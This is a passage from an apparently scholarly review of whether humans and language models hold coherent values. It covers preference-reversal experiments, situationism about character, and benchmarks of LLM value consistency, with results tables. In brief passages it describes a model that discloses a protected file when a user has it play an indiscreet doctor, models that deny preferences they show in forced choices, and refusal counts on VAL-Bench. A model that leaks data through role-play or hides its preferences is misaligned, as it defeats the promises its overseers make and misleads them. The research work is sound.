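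Some experiments fit Plott's view. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu carried out trades like those above with people who reversed, and most of them soon stopped. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that after five rounds of an auction, people's bids for such gambles generally agreed with their choices.

A participant who loses $1.20 three times has a good reason to make her answers agree, and she can do it by changing her price, her choice or both. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found in 2009 that market experience made the usual reversals rarer but the opposite kind more common. If participants had been discovering settled preferences, the opposite reversals should not have increased.

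People's answers may also be consistent with each other yet depend on an arbitrary number they heard first. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an unpleasant noise. They asked some participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for listening for various lengths of time. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, so each group's answers would pass a test of coherence. But participants who had first been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

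If people discover their preferences, practice should lead them to the same ordering whichever questions they start with, but if they construct their preferences, practice should make each person consistent while leaving traces of the starting point. The evidence is mixed even for gambles, which people can repeat many times in an afternoon with quick and exact feedback. An official who weighs health against privacy has no such training, because nobody profits from her inconsistencies and she may never learn whether a file she withheld would have prevented an infection. Even if Plott is right about experienced traders, her answers may remain at his first stage for her whole career.

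### Doris's doubts about character

The philosopher John Doris drew the broader conclusion that "people typically lack character" from experiments in which small changes in a situation have large effects. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with a 1972 study in which people leaving a phone booth came across someone who had dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a coin planted in the booth, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. Doris argues that we would expect a compassionate person to help either way, but a coin seems to matter more than compassion.

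Doris denies that most people have *robust* traits, which show in behaviour across very different situations, including those that make the behaviour hard. He accepts that people have *local* traits, such as being helpful whenever one has just found a coin, and allows that these may be stable over time. He thinks a detailed enough inventory of someone's local traits would let us predict much of what she does. His view of the facts is close to Mischel and Shoda's, but they disagree about whether a person's local traits form a coherent whole. Doris calls the typical personality *fragmented*, because the same person can be disposed to be honest in one setting and dishonest in others.

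According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), the most common reply is that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought. If so, ordinary people's failure to be compassionate is no objection to a theory of what virtue is. This reply may save the theory, but it doesn't help an observer find out what ordinary people value.

Rachana Kamtekar argues that consistency depends on a person's own outlook, including her values, goals and plans, so conduct that seems erratic to others can make sense in light of them. Other philosophers suggest that the experiments cited as evidence of inconsistency set one virtue against another. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 65 per cent continued to the highest level. They may have felt compassion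 but given obedience more weight. In another version, two authorities gave contradictory orders and the participants stopped almost at once, as one would expect if they had cared about the victim all along and no longer had a clear order to weigh against that concern.

Other results fit less well. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Those with the stranger may have trusted the stranger's judgement. But the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that people in such experiments are afraid of embarrassment. Few participants would cite that as a reason for not helping someone who might be hurt. If Sabini and Silver are right, then in Watson's terms participants were motivated to avoid embarrassment but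 didn't value avoiding it. Their values could have been the same with and without the stranger, but an observer couldn't have read those values from what they did.

The coin is the hardest case for Kamtekar, because hardly anyone has an outlook on which finding a coin is a reason to help. The coin study is also weak evidence, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports problems in replicating it, although many other studies have found that mood affects helping. Conduct outside the laboratory may be less discouraging. In about nine in ten of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in. On average, however, fewer than four of the roughly sixteen people present did so.

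Kamtekar's reply helps an observer only if the observer establishes a person's outlook before seeing how that person acts. The researchers at the camp worked in this order, asking which situations mattered before looking for patterns. Someone could study compassion the same way, by asking people when they think a stranger's trouble is their business and then checking whether their helping follows those conditions in situations they hadn't thought of.

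## Testing language models with forced choices

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without letting it see its earlier answers. Nobody could test the official this way, because by the tenth file about the same patient she would notice the repetition and try to be consistent. If the model's answers are consistent, it can't be because it remembers what it said before.

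Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to argue that language models develop coherent values as they become more capable. Much of the later work on models' values either builds on their method or tries to show where it goes wrong.

### Fitting one ranking to many answers

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They put each question in both orders and usually asked it ten times, with the *temperature* (the randomness setting) at its ordinary value of 1. They took the share of answers in favour of an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

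Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs that the answers so far had left close. They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which is a near relative of Bradley and Terry's. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and

P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

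where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 1, *x* should win 76 per cent of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts comparisons that the researchers left out of the fitting, the more coherent they take the preferences to be.

Models with higher scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability) answered more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. These models also produced fewer preference cycles. If a model settled each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

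The researchers also tested whether the utilities fit expected utility theory, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing should have the average of the two outcomes' utilities. The more capable models came closer to this, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with a future election. Probes trained on the models' internal activations could predict the utilities of outcomes, and did so better in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

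From this they concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that models don't merely repeat opinions from their training data. The evidence does show that a model's answers are related to each other. It is weaker evidence of values, partly because many of the questions are easy. Almost any way of scoring outcomes puts a fall in poverty above an asteroid impact, and choices between outcomes so far apart will rarely form a cycle. If a model scored each outcome by how favourably people tend to write about it, its choices would still be decisive and free of cycles, a utility function would fit them, and a probe could find the score inside the model.

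An orderly set of answers also doesn't show that the ordering is the model's own, because a model can express several different coherent orderings. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump.

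Their best-known result is a set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. They varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted a curve for each, with utility rising as the logarithm of that number. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly, so only a large set of comparisons reveals the preference.

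### When a model always answers "A"

Some models chose the first option whichever outcome it was. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when "A" was $3,000 and "B" was a car, and also when the two were swapped. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

When a model gives the same letter in both orders of the options, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. A model with no preference still has to name a letter, and it may do so by always answering A. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. The researchers found that, across many models, this averaging made the utilities much better at predicting other choices.

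The car example supports their interpretation well, because the habit appears only between the amounts at which the model clearly prefers one option or the other. But a model might also fall back on "A" when it finds a question confusing. Averaging over the two orders gives the same result for a considered tie as for a failure to consider the question.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues test whether preferences like these still hold when the outcomes change. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A to B when A has more of what made it attractive.

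Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three better and three worse versions of each by changing one property. They call the original and its six variants a *ladder*. In their example, the original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The lowest is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is a happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. Both also last ten minutes.

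A badly ordered ladder would make a sensible model look incoherent, so the researchers checked 146 ladders with another model, GPT-5.5. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 chose the better outcome in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons within it, ranked all seven outcomes in the intended order, and didn't find strong evidence that the steps changed something other than the stated property. This left 100 ladders.

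The main test compares each of the seven outcomes on a ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it, such as that someone saves an alligator from death. The researchers give the model each pair 20 times, ten in each order. One ladder takes 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200 questions, and all 100 take about 420,000 for each model. For each ladder and fixed statement, the researchers plot how often each outcome wins, which gives 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcomes improve. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent pass, but if the fifth figure were 48, the curve would fail.

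One curve from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, shows a failure. When the model compared the happiness ladder with saving the alligator, it chose the human's happiness less often at the fourth level than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

The table gives the percentage of curves that never fall, which the researchers call *strict monotonicity*. It also gives the percentage with a statistically significant upward trend by the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which a curve can pass despite small dips. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the question before answering.

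| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
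| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – | 81.5 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – | 83.6 | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 | – | 84.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – | 87.4 | – |

On average, 59.5 per cent of curves never fall. When the models compared two outcomes from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. Yet when the alternative to each was an alligator, they often chose the better outcome less frequently than the worse one.

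The results also give little support to the claim that coherence grows with scale. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best with reasoning on or off. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. But these models span a narrower range of ability than those in *Utility Engineering*, which included models with only half a billion parameters. Companies also often train small models to copy larger ones, a process called distillation, so a small model's coherence may come from the larger model it copied. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation makes preferences more coherent.

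Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. The effect was much less clear in the other three models, with scores rising by 4 points for Opus and 2 for Nemotron, and falling by 9 for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Reasoning made significant upward trends less common in all six models tested with and without it.

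Two further measures show that the models respond to the ladders even when they fail the strict test. The first fits the closest curve that moves in only one direction, which explained 93 per cent of the variation on average. The second tests prediction. For each ladder, the researchers used 80 per cent of the 210 pairs to estimate how much each step up the ladder raised the odds that the model would choose the ladder outcome, allowing for some fixed statements being harder to beat than others. They then used these estimates to predict the remaining pairs. Given one answer in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it chose the fixed statement, the predicted probability of choosing the ladder outcome was higher for the first 91.8 per cent of the time. With the levels shuffled at random, this fell to 66.4 per cent.

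A better outcome is therefore usually more likely to be chosen, including in comparisons left out of the calculation. Those comparisons use the same ladders and fixed statements, so the result doesn't show that the preferences extend to new subjects.

### How strict the strict test is

A curve fails if it dips even once, and a dip can easily happen by chance. Suppose a model would choose one outcome 50 per cent of the time and a better one 60 per cent of the time. If it gives 20 independent answers for each, there is about a one in five chance that the better outcome will win less often. A curve has six such steps. A model whose choices followed Thurstone's formula perfectly could therefore fail many of these tests even though its average preferences were in perfect order.

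Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer whenever it is given the same text. This reduces chance dips, but ten identical answers contain little more information than one. If a small change of wording alters the model's answer in one of the two orders, the win rate changes by 50 percentage points. The test for an upward trend treats all 20 answers as independent, so it probably finds significant trends too often.

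An appendix describes measures that would separate chance dips from real ones, such as counting only reversals too large for sampling error to explain, but the paper gives no results for them. It would also help to count separately the reversals that change which option the model usually chooses. If the model chooses happiness over saving the alligator 90 per cent of the time at the sixth level and 80 per cent at the seventh, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both levels to saving the alligator, so there is no cycle. If the figures are 60 and 40, there is a cycle, because the model prefers the sixth level to saving the alligator, saving the alligator to the seventh level, and, when asked directly, the seventh level to the sixth.

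The test is also too easy in some ways. A model that answers "A" to every question chooses the ladder outcome in all ten trials where it comes first and in none of the ten where it comes second. Its win rate is 50 per cent at every level, so all its curves are flat and pass, giving it a score of 100 per cent, higher than any model in the table. A model that tossed a fair coin for each answer would be just as indifferent to the outcomes, but fewer than one in 500 of its curves would pass.

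A model that always answered "A" would be right in only half of the direct comparisons. The lowest reported figure is 90.8 per cent, so none of the models with a reported figure does this. But a model could answer "A" only in the comparisons it finds hard, and Mazeika and colleagues found this habit in GPT-4o. Such a model scores higher on the strict test because of how it expresses indifference, whatever its values.

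A curve is also flat when the fixed statement is so good that every outcome on the ladder loses to it, or so bad that every outcome beats it. This seems to have helped Opus 4.6, whose average curve hardly rises. With reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of its curves never fall but only 58 per cent have a significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent pass without a detectable trend. Like the official's decisions on files where one consideration is overwhelming, these curves barely test a priority. The test would be more informative if the fixed statement for each ladder lay between that ladder's worst and best outcomes.

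Similar caution is needed with the low score of GLM-4.5 Base, a text predictor that has not been trained to be an assistant. The researchers take the score as support for the view that such a model contains many possible characters, from which later training selects one. They couldn't count its answers as they did for the other models, so they used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so a curve could fail because of a dip too small to show up in a count of 20 answers. An appendix attributes the low score to a trend in the wrong direction, but that is hard to reconcile with the significant upward trends in 87.4 per cent of the model's curves.

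Wording may also explain some of the reversals. The middle outcome of each ladder comes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, while Opus wrote the other six. In the happiness ladder, the middle outcome is a plain sentence of seven words, and the one below it describes the feeling carefully in more than 20. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's first reversal was between these two. A model that favours vivid detail would reverse them even if it valued greater happiness. Repeating the test with the middle outcomes rewritten in the style of their neighbours could check this.

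Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring outcomes apart, and that each ladder changes only one property, whereas real choices often involve several competing ones. They found more reversals in some subjects than in others. When models answered without reasoning, 38 per cent of curves about personal freedom and 40 per cent about religion never fell, compared with 68 per cent about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. But only one ladder is about religion, three are about personal freedom and four are about life and species, so the differences may come from those particular ladders.

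The study gives good reason to doubt that a model's choices follow a precise ranking of outcomes, but less reason to doubt that they follow a rough one, which may be all that *Utility Engineering* measured. This matters to someone who has to rely on a model, because a rough ranking predicts choices between outcomes ranked far apart but not between those ranked close together.

### Ranking values instead of outcomes

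Neither study ranks values directly. Preferring a happier human to a rescued alligator is a preference between outcomes, and several values could produce it.

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues tried to rank models' values directly in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), using a method called LitmusValues. They gave models thousands of dilemmas, many about risks such as an AI seeking power, each with two possible actions. They labelled each action with the values behind it, from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and care. When a model chose an action, this counted as a win for the values behind it over the values behind the other action. The researchers turned these results into ratings with the system used to rate chess players. The ratings helped predict risky choices in the dilemmas and harmful behaviour in HarmBench, a separate set of tests.

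Prediction of this kind is a good sign, because it tests the ratings on material that wasn't used to produce them. But one choice can count as a win for several values. If care and privacy usually supported the same action, both ratings would rise even if only care affected the model's choices. To separate their effects, the labels would need to vary independently, as the attributes in a good conjoint design do.

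Tim built his ranking on a dataset from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues. The dataset has tens of thousands of requests that each bring two values into tension, and it covers more than 3,000 values. The models answer in their own words instead of choosing a letter, and another model scores how strongly the answer expresses each value. Tim fitted Bradley and Terry's formula to these scores. The ranking only sometimes predicted how a model would answer new requests.

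More than 3,000 values form over four million pairs, so the dataset has no direct comparison for most pairs. The formula ranks copyright against playfulness, for example, through chains of other comparisons, and it assumes that these chains give the right answer. The ranking therefore assumes the kind of coherence that Ajayi and colleagues set out to test.

Where researchers did compare every pair among a few values, inferences from chains were sometimes wrong. *The Staircase of Ethics* reports that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek tend to prefer care to sanctity and sanctity to fairness, yet are almost evenly divided between care and fairness, with win rates of 52 to 54 per cent. The study calls this an intransitive cycle, but the preferences are still transitive as long as care wins narrowly. They do, however, conflict with a single scale of strengths. If care won 60 per cent of its conflicts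 with sanctity, and sanctity won 60 per cent of its conflicts with fairness, the formula would predict that care wins 69 per cent of its conflicts with fairness.

Differences in context could explain this, as they could explain a cycle in the official's record. In 2026, researchers proposed recording such differences in a *priority graph*, which shows values and instructions as points and uses arrows to show which takes precedence in a particular context. The arrows can change direction when the context changes. Like any conditional ordering, the graph can't predict anything without a rule for when they do.

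Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions and placed the models' and people's answers on the same ten dimensions. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Most of them were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other.

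Mazeika and colleagues also found that the more capable models had increasingly similar utilities. They suspect overlapping training data is the cause, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the later training that turns models into controllable assistants. On either explanation, the models are like ten officials who give the same answers because they attended the same course, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that each one has found or formed the same values.

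### When the answer depends on the form of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge these rankings most directly in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They repeated the comparison of lives in 11 countries, but had GPT-4o answer on a scale instead of choosing between two letters. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean towards one country, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When the scale had a fifth point in the middle for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

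The forced choice may have created the ranking. A person who thinks two lives are equally valuable but has to pick one might rely on some trivial association and choose the same way every time. Her answers would form a perfect ranking based on something she doesn't think matters.

Models may also choose "no preference" because developers train them not to express prejudice, and it is the safe answer. Mazeika and colleagues had expected GPT-4o to deny its preferences when asked openly, and a neutral option gives it a chance to do so. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates. To test the exchange rate, an experimenter could offer the neutral option for unequal numbers, such as two Japanese lives against ten American lives. A model that values everyone equally should save the ten, so trivial tie-breaking would be a poor explanation if it saved the two.

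The rest of the study strengthens the general worry. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries with human answers in the study.

In another test, the models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example by being more individualist or more collectivist. Whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately made a significant difference on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did asking for reasons first and telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers consider these roles too similar to justify different judgments, but that is debatable. A coach might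 admire a letter that a manager would reject, and in that case the change could reflect a conditional ordering, which could not explain a change caused by reversing a list of options.

In Mazeika and colleagues' own checks, GPT-4o and its smaller version gave very similar utilities when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or put pages of unrelated computer code in front. These results can be reconciled with Khan and colleagues' findings. Mazeika and colleagues always kept a forced choice between two outcomes and averaged over both orders, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer the model could give. GPT-4o's ranking may be stable within one form of question and disappear in another, as people's preferences between gambles do when they price the gambles instead of choosing between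 them.

In an example from *STONIC* (2026), the model GLM-4.7 faced one situation with several possible responses. It rated the third response highest, chose the first when it had to compare them, and wrote mainly about safety and control when it composed its own answer. Averaging these results would produce a profile that describes none of them. *STONIC* therefore recommends limiting each conclusion to the evidence for it. For example, if higher ratings go with more frequent choices, a researcher may conclude that ratings predict choices, but not that they predict what the model will write.

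### Tests that don't need a right answer

Economists who ask people what they would pay for cleaner rivers face a similar problem, since nobody knows the true figure. Instead, they check whether the answers vary as real valuations would. Fewer households should accept a programme as its price rises, and people should be willing to pay more if the improvement is larger or their income is higher. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these checks to six language models' answers to a published survey about water quality.

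Two older models failed the most basic check for a household with an income of $75,000. The two newest passed every check of this kind that the researchers could score, but diverged on *convergent validity*, which is whether different ways of measuring the same value agree. Newer models' answers may therefore be orderly within one method while it remains unclear which method to believe. A model might also pass these checks because it knows economics, since economics textbooks teach that demand falls as prices rise.

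*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies a similar idea to moral decisions by AI agents. It tests nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas, and treats the model, its tools and the software around it as a single agent, because any of these can change the decision. It looks for four properties:

- *Verdict stability*: surface features of the case don't change the decision.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise along one scale, the decision may stay the same or change at some threshold, but it may not go back and forth.
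- *Decisiveness*: the agent doesn't treat indistinguishable cases in opposite ways. Declining to act is acceptable if it does so predictably.
- *Pareto viability*: a name taken from the principle that one shouldn't choose an option when another is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four property scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. An agent that scores 0.9 on three properties and 0.1 on the fourth gets 0.52, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.7.

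This version of monotonicity avoids one weakness of the ladders because it is based on the agent's usual decision. If that decision stays the same, a fall from 90 to 80 per cent in how often the agent chooses the better outcome doesn't count as a violation. This version also fits the case of the official. Wherever her threshold lies, she may refuse to disclose a record when one person is at risk and disclose it when 50 are, but she may not disclose at ten, refuse at 20 and disclose again at 30. That pattern would be hard to explain by any weights on health and privacy.

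An agent that declines to act in every case can still have the first three properties without weighing anything, because its decision is stable, never goes back and forth and is perfectly predictable. Testing for the fourth property might reveal this if at least one dilemma includes an action that is better than doing nothing in every respect. If every action has some drawback, an experimenter would have to raise the stakes until declining became very hard to defend, and see whether the agent ever chose to act.

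## Comparing language models' priorities across contexts and actions

Suppose a hospital tests a language model and finds that it puts patients' privacy first. In use, the model withholds a file from a nurse, but recites the same file when a user asks it to play an indiscreet doctor. Whether this is inconsistent depends on whether we expect consistency from the model across all the characters it plays, or only from each character separately.

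### Which agent has the values

There are at least three candidates:

- *The trained model* is the fixed set of numbers that produces every answer, whatever the instructions.
- *The character* is the speaker that the text presents, such as a helpful assistant or the indiscreet doctor.
- *The model under one set of instructions* is what the hospital installs.

A model might withhold a file when instructed to act as a privacy officer and disclose it when instructed to act as a public health investigator. If the agent is the trained model, it may have a single ordering of priorities that depends on its role. If the agent is the character, there are two agents, and they contradict each other no more than two officials who disagree. If the agent is the model under a particular set of instructions, there are also two agents. But on this last definition, if the privacy officer discloses files more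 readily after a chat about chess, one agent has changed its ordering, because the instructions are the same.

A character and a set of instructions can also come apart, because a model may gradually stop playing the part it was given.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to treat a language model as a single agent. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, report that many early studies treated a model as one individual. In 2023 a study led by Grgur Kovač challenged this by showing that context strongly affected the values ChatGPT expressed, and suggested that a model can produce many different sets of values. Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, in which one model answered as various American politicians, also suggests this.

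This flexibility lets anyone defending a model explain away a change in its priorities by saying that a different agent was speaking, just as an observer of the official could treat every file as its own context. The observer should therefore decide who the agent is before seeing the results, based on what he intends to rely on. The hospital relies on the model under the hospital's instructions. A developer who promises that no user can talk the model into revealing a file is making a claim about the trained model, which the indiscreet doctor refutes.

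Once he has fixed the agent, the observer should test it several times in each context. If its priorities vary as much within a context as between contexts, he has found no ordering. If they are steady within each context but differ between them, something about the context affects them, and he can ask whether it could be a reason for the difference, such as the role, or is irrelevant, such as the chess.

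### The same questionnaire after different conversations

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested for irrelevant influences of this kind. They gave 21 models from six families a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values after short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess. A second copy of each model played the user. After the two copies had exchanged three messages, the researchers asked each item separately, following the same conversation, so no answer could influence another.

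The researchers ranked the ten values after each topic and correlated the rankings. The table shows the average correlation between topics for some of the models when they weren't playing a character.

| Model | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.73 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.47 |
| Phi-2 | 0.30 |
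| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 |

With ten values, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that a value typically moves by one or two places. A correlation of 0.17 is close to what shuffling the values at random would produce. Kovač and colleagues cite a study in which people's rankings at ages 20 and 28 had a correlation of 0.59. They warn that the comparison favors the models, since eight years of early adulthood should change a person more than a chat about chess changes a model.

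A conversation about chess gives no reason to care less about tradition, so the lower figures don't reflect a conditional ordering. They could reflect sensitivity to the topic or no ordering at all. Comparing Llama 2's rankings after two separate conversations about chess would help to distinguish these possibilities. If those rankings differed as much as its rankings after chess and after grammar, the change of topic would not explain the differences.

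In a second experiment, the models played 60 characters from Tolkien's stories or 50 real people. The researchers tested whether a character who valued benevolence, for example, more than the others after one topic still did after another. The best model had a correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, below the 0.57 and 0.66 that the researchers took from two studies of young people.

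Longer conversations made this worse. For Mixtral playing Tolkien's characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. Yet each character's own ranking of the ten values stayed about as stable between topics as before. Both results are possible because the characters drifted towards the same profile. Someone who takes Gandalf to be the agent would say he gradually lost his values, while someone who takes the trained model to be the agent could say its usual priorities were showing through. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from training models to be assistants.

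They also checked the questionnaire against behaviour by having the characters decide how many of ten coins to give to beggars. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more and those who scored higher on power gave less, but even the strongest correlation was below 0.3. The models are old, so the figures matter less than the method, which later studies of context could copy.

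### Whether one session reads like one person

Rozen and colleagues looked for consistency within a session instead of between sessions. People who value power highly tend to value benevolence less, and people who value self-direction tend to value stimulation too. If a single coherent character produces a model's answers in one session, those answers should show the same pattern as people's values.

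The researchers gave six models a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. The models included GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model answered 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures. The basic prompt asked how much each described person was "like you". The other prompts added a name, demographic details, a character the model had invented, or one value to emphasise, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

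The researchers compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. For each model and prompt, they drew a map of the 19 values, placing values close together if their scores rose and fell together. They then measured each map's distance from the human map, with zero meaning a perfect match. The distances ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 under the basic prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 when the prompt emphasised one value.

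The poor match under the basic prompt is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because the models' answers varied too little for a map to show much. If the official filled in the questionnaire 300 times and gave identical answers each time, she would be perfectly consistent, but nobody could correlate her scores. The models' inconsistent answers to items measuring the same value are better evidence of incoherence. GPT-4 also gave an odd ranking, with obedience to rules first and care for people close to oneself 18th, while people on average rank them 16th and first.

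Rozen and colleagues explained the good match when one value was emphasised by lining up the scores around Schwartz's circle. The emphasised value scored highest, its neighbours somewhat lower, and the values opposite it lowest. Five of the six models followed this pattern closely without being told how to score the other 18 values.

If the trained model is the agent, this rule could count as a conditional ordering, because it is orderly and covers many contexts. If each character is an agent, the experiment produced 19 kinds of agents with coherent values. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that the model would give anything up for these values. A novelist who knows which values usually go together can write coherent characters without sharing any of their priorities, and the model may be doing the same.

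### Arguing for both sides

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 114,745 pairs of opposed requests, drawn from Wikipedia sections about controversies, that press the model to take a position. In one pair, the first request asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. The model answers each request separately, and a second model scores how far the two answers agree.

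The final score runs from 0, if the answers always contradict each other, to 100, if they always agree. A model gets 100 for a pair if it refuses both requests and 50 if it refuses only one. Gupta and colleagues count refusals this way because developers often use them to keep models consistent. But refusals reveal little about a model's priorities, so the last column of the table shows the score without the pairs that include a refusal, recalculated from the published figures.

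| Model | Consistency | Refused one (%) | Refused both (%) | Consistency without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4 | 15.1 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 67 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 42.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 19.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19 |
| GLM-4.5 Air Base | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7 |

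Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but removing refusals hardly changes the models' ranking. Claude models also often replied that they lacked the information to answer. Sonnet 4 did so for both requests in 15 per cent of pairs. Even if all those pairs scored 100, its remaining answers would average about 63, far above GPT-4o's. The judging model also gives lower scores than people do. A set of answers written to agree received 82 from the model and 99 from human annotators, so a score near 70 is closer to the top than it appears.

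The low scores are harder to interpret. Presenting sweatshops as harmful or helpful in a request doesn't change what they do to workers, so a model that changes sides with the request isn't showing a conditional ordering of welfare and growth. It may have no view, or it may have one but put doing what the user asks ahead of stating it, as a debating coach does when she writes speeches for both teams. The test would record that stable priority as inconsistency. An experimenter could check by asking the model, in neutral words, which of its two essays is more accurate.

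Models, including those that almost never refused, were more consistent on issues of wider public interest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training concentrates on well-known issues. If so, some of this consistency comes from learning positions on individual issues and would not carry over to an obscure dispute that raises the same values. Letting models reason first affected them differently, raising the larger Qwen3 model's score to 57 but leaving Sonnet 4's unchanged.

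### When the answer gets longer

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) tested whether a model's priorities change when a user wants a longer answer, which gives the model no reason to change them. They used five small open models, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

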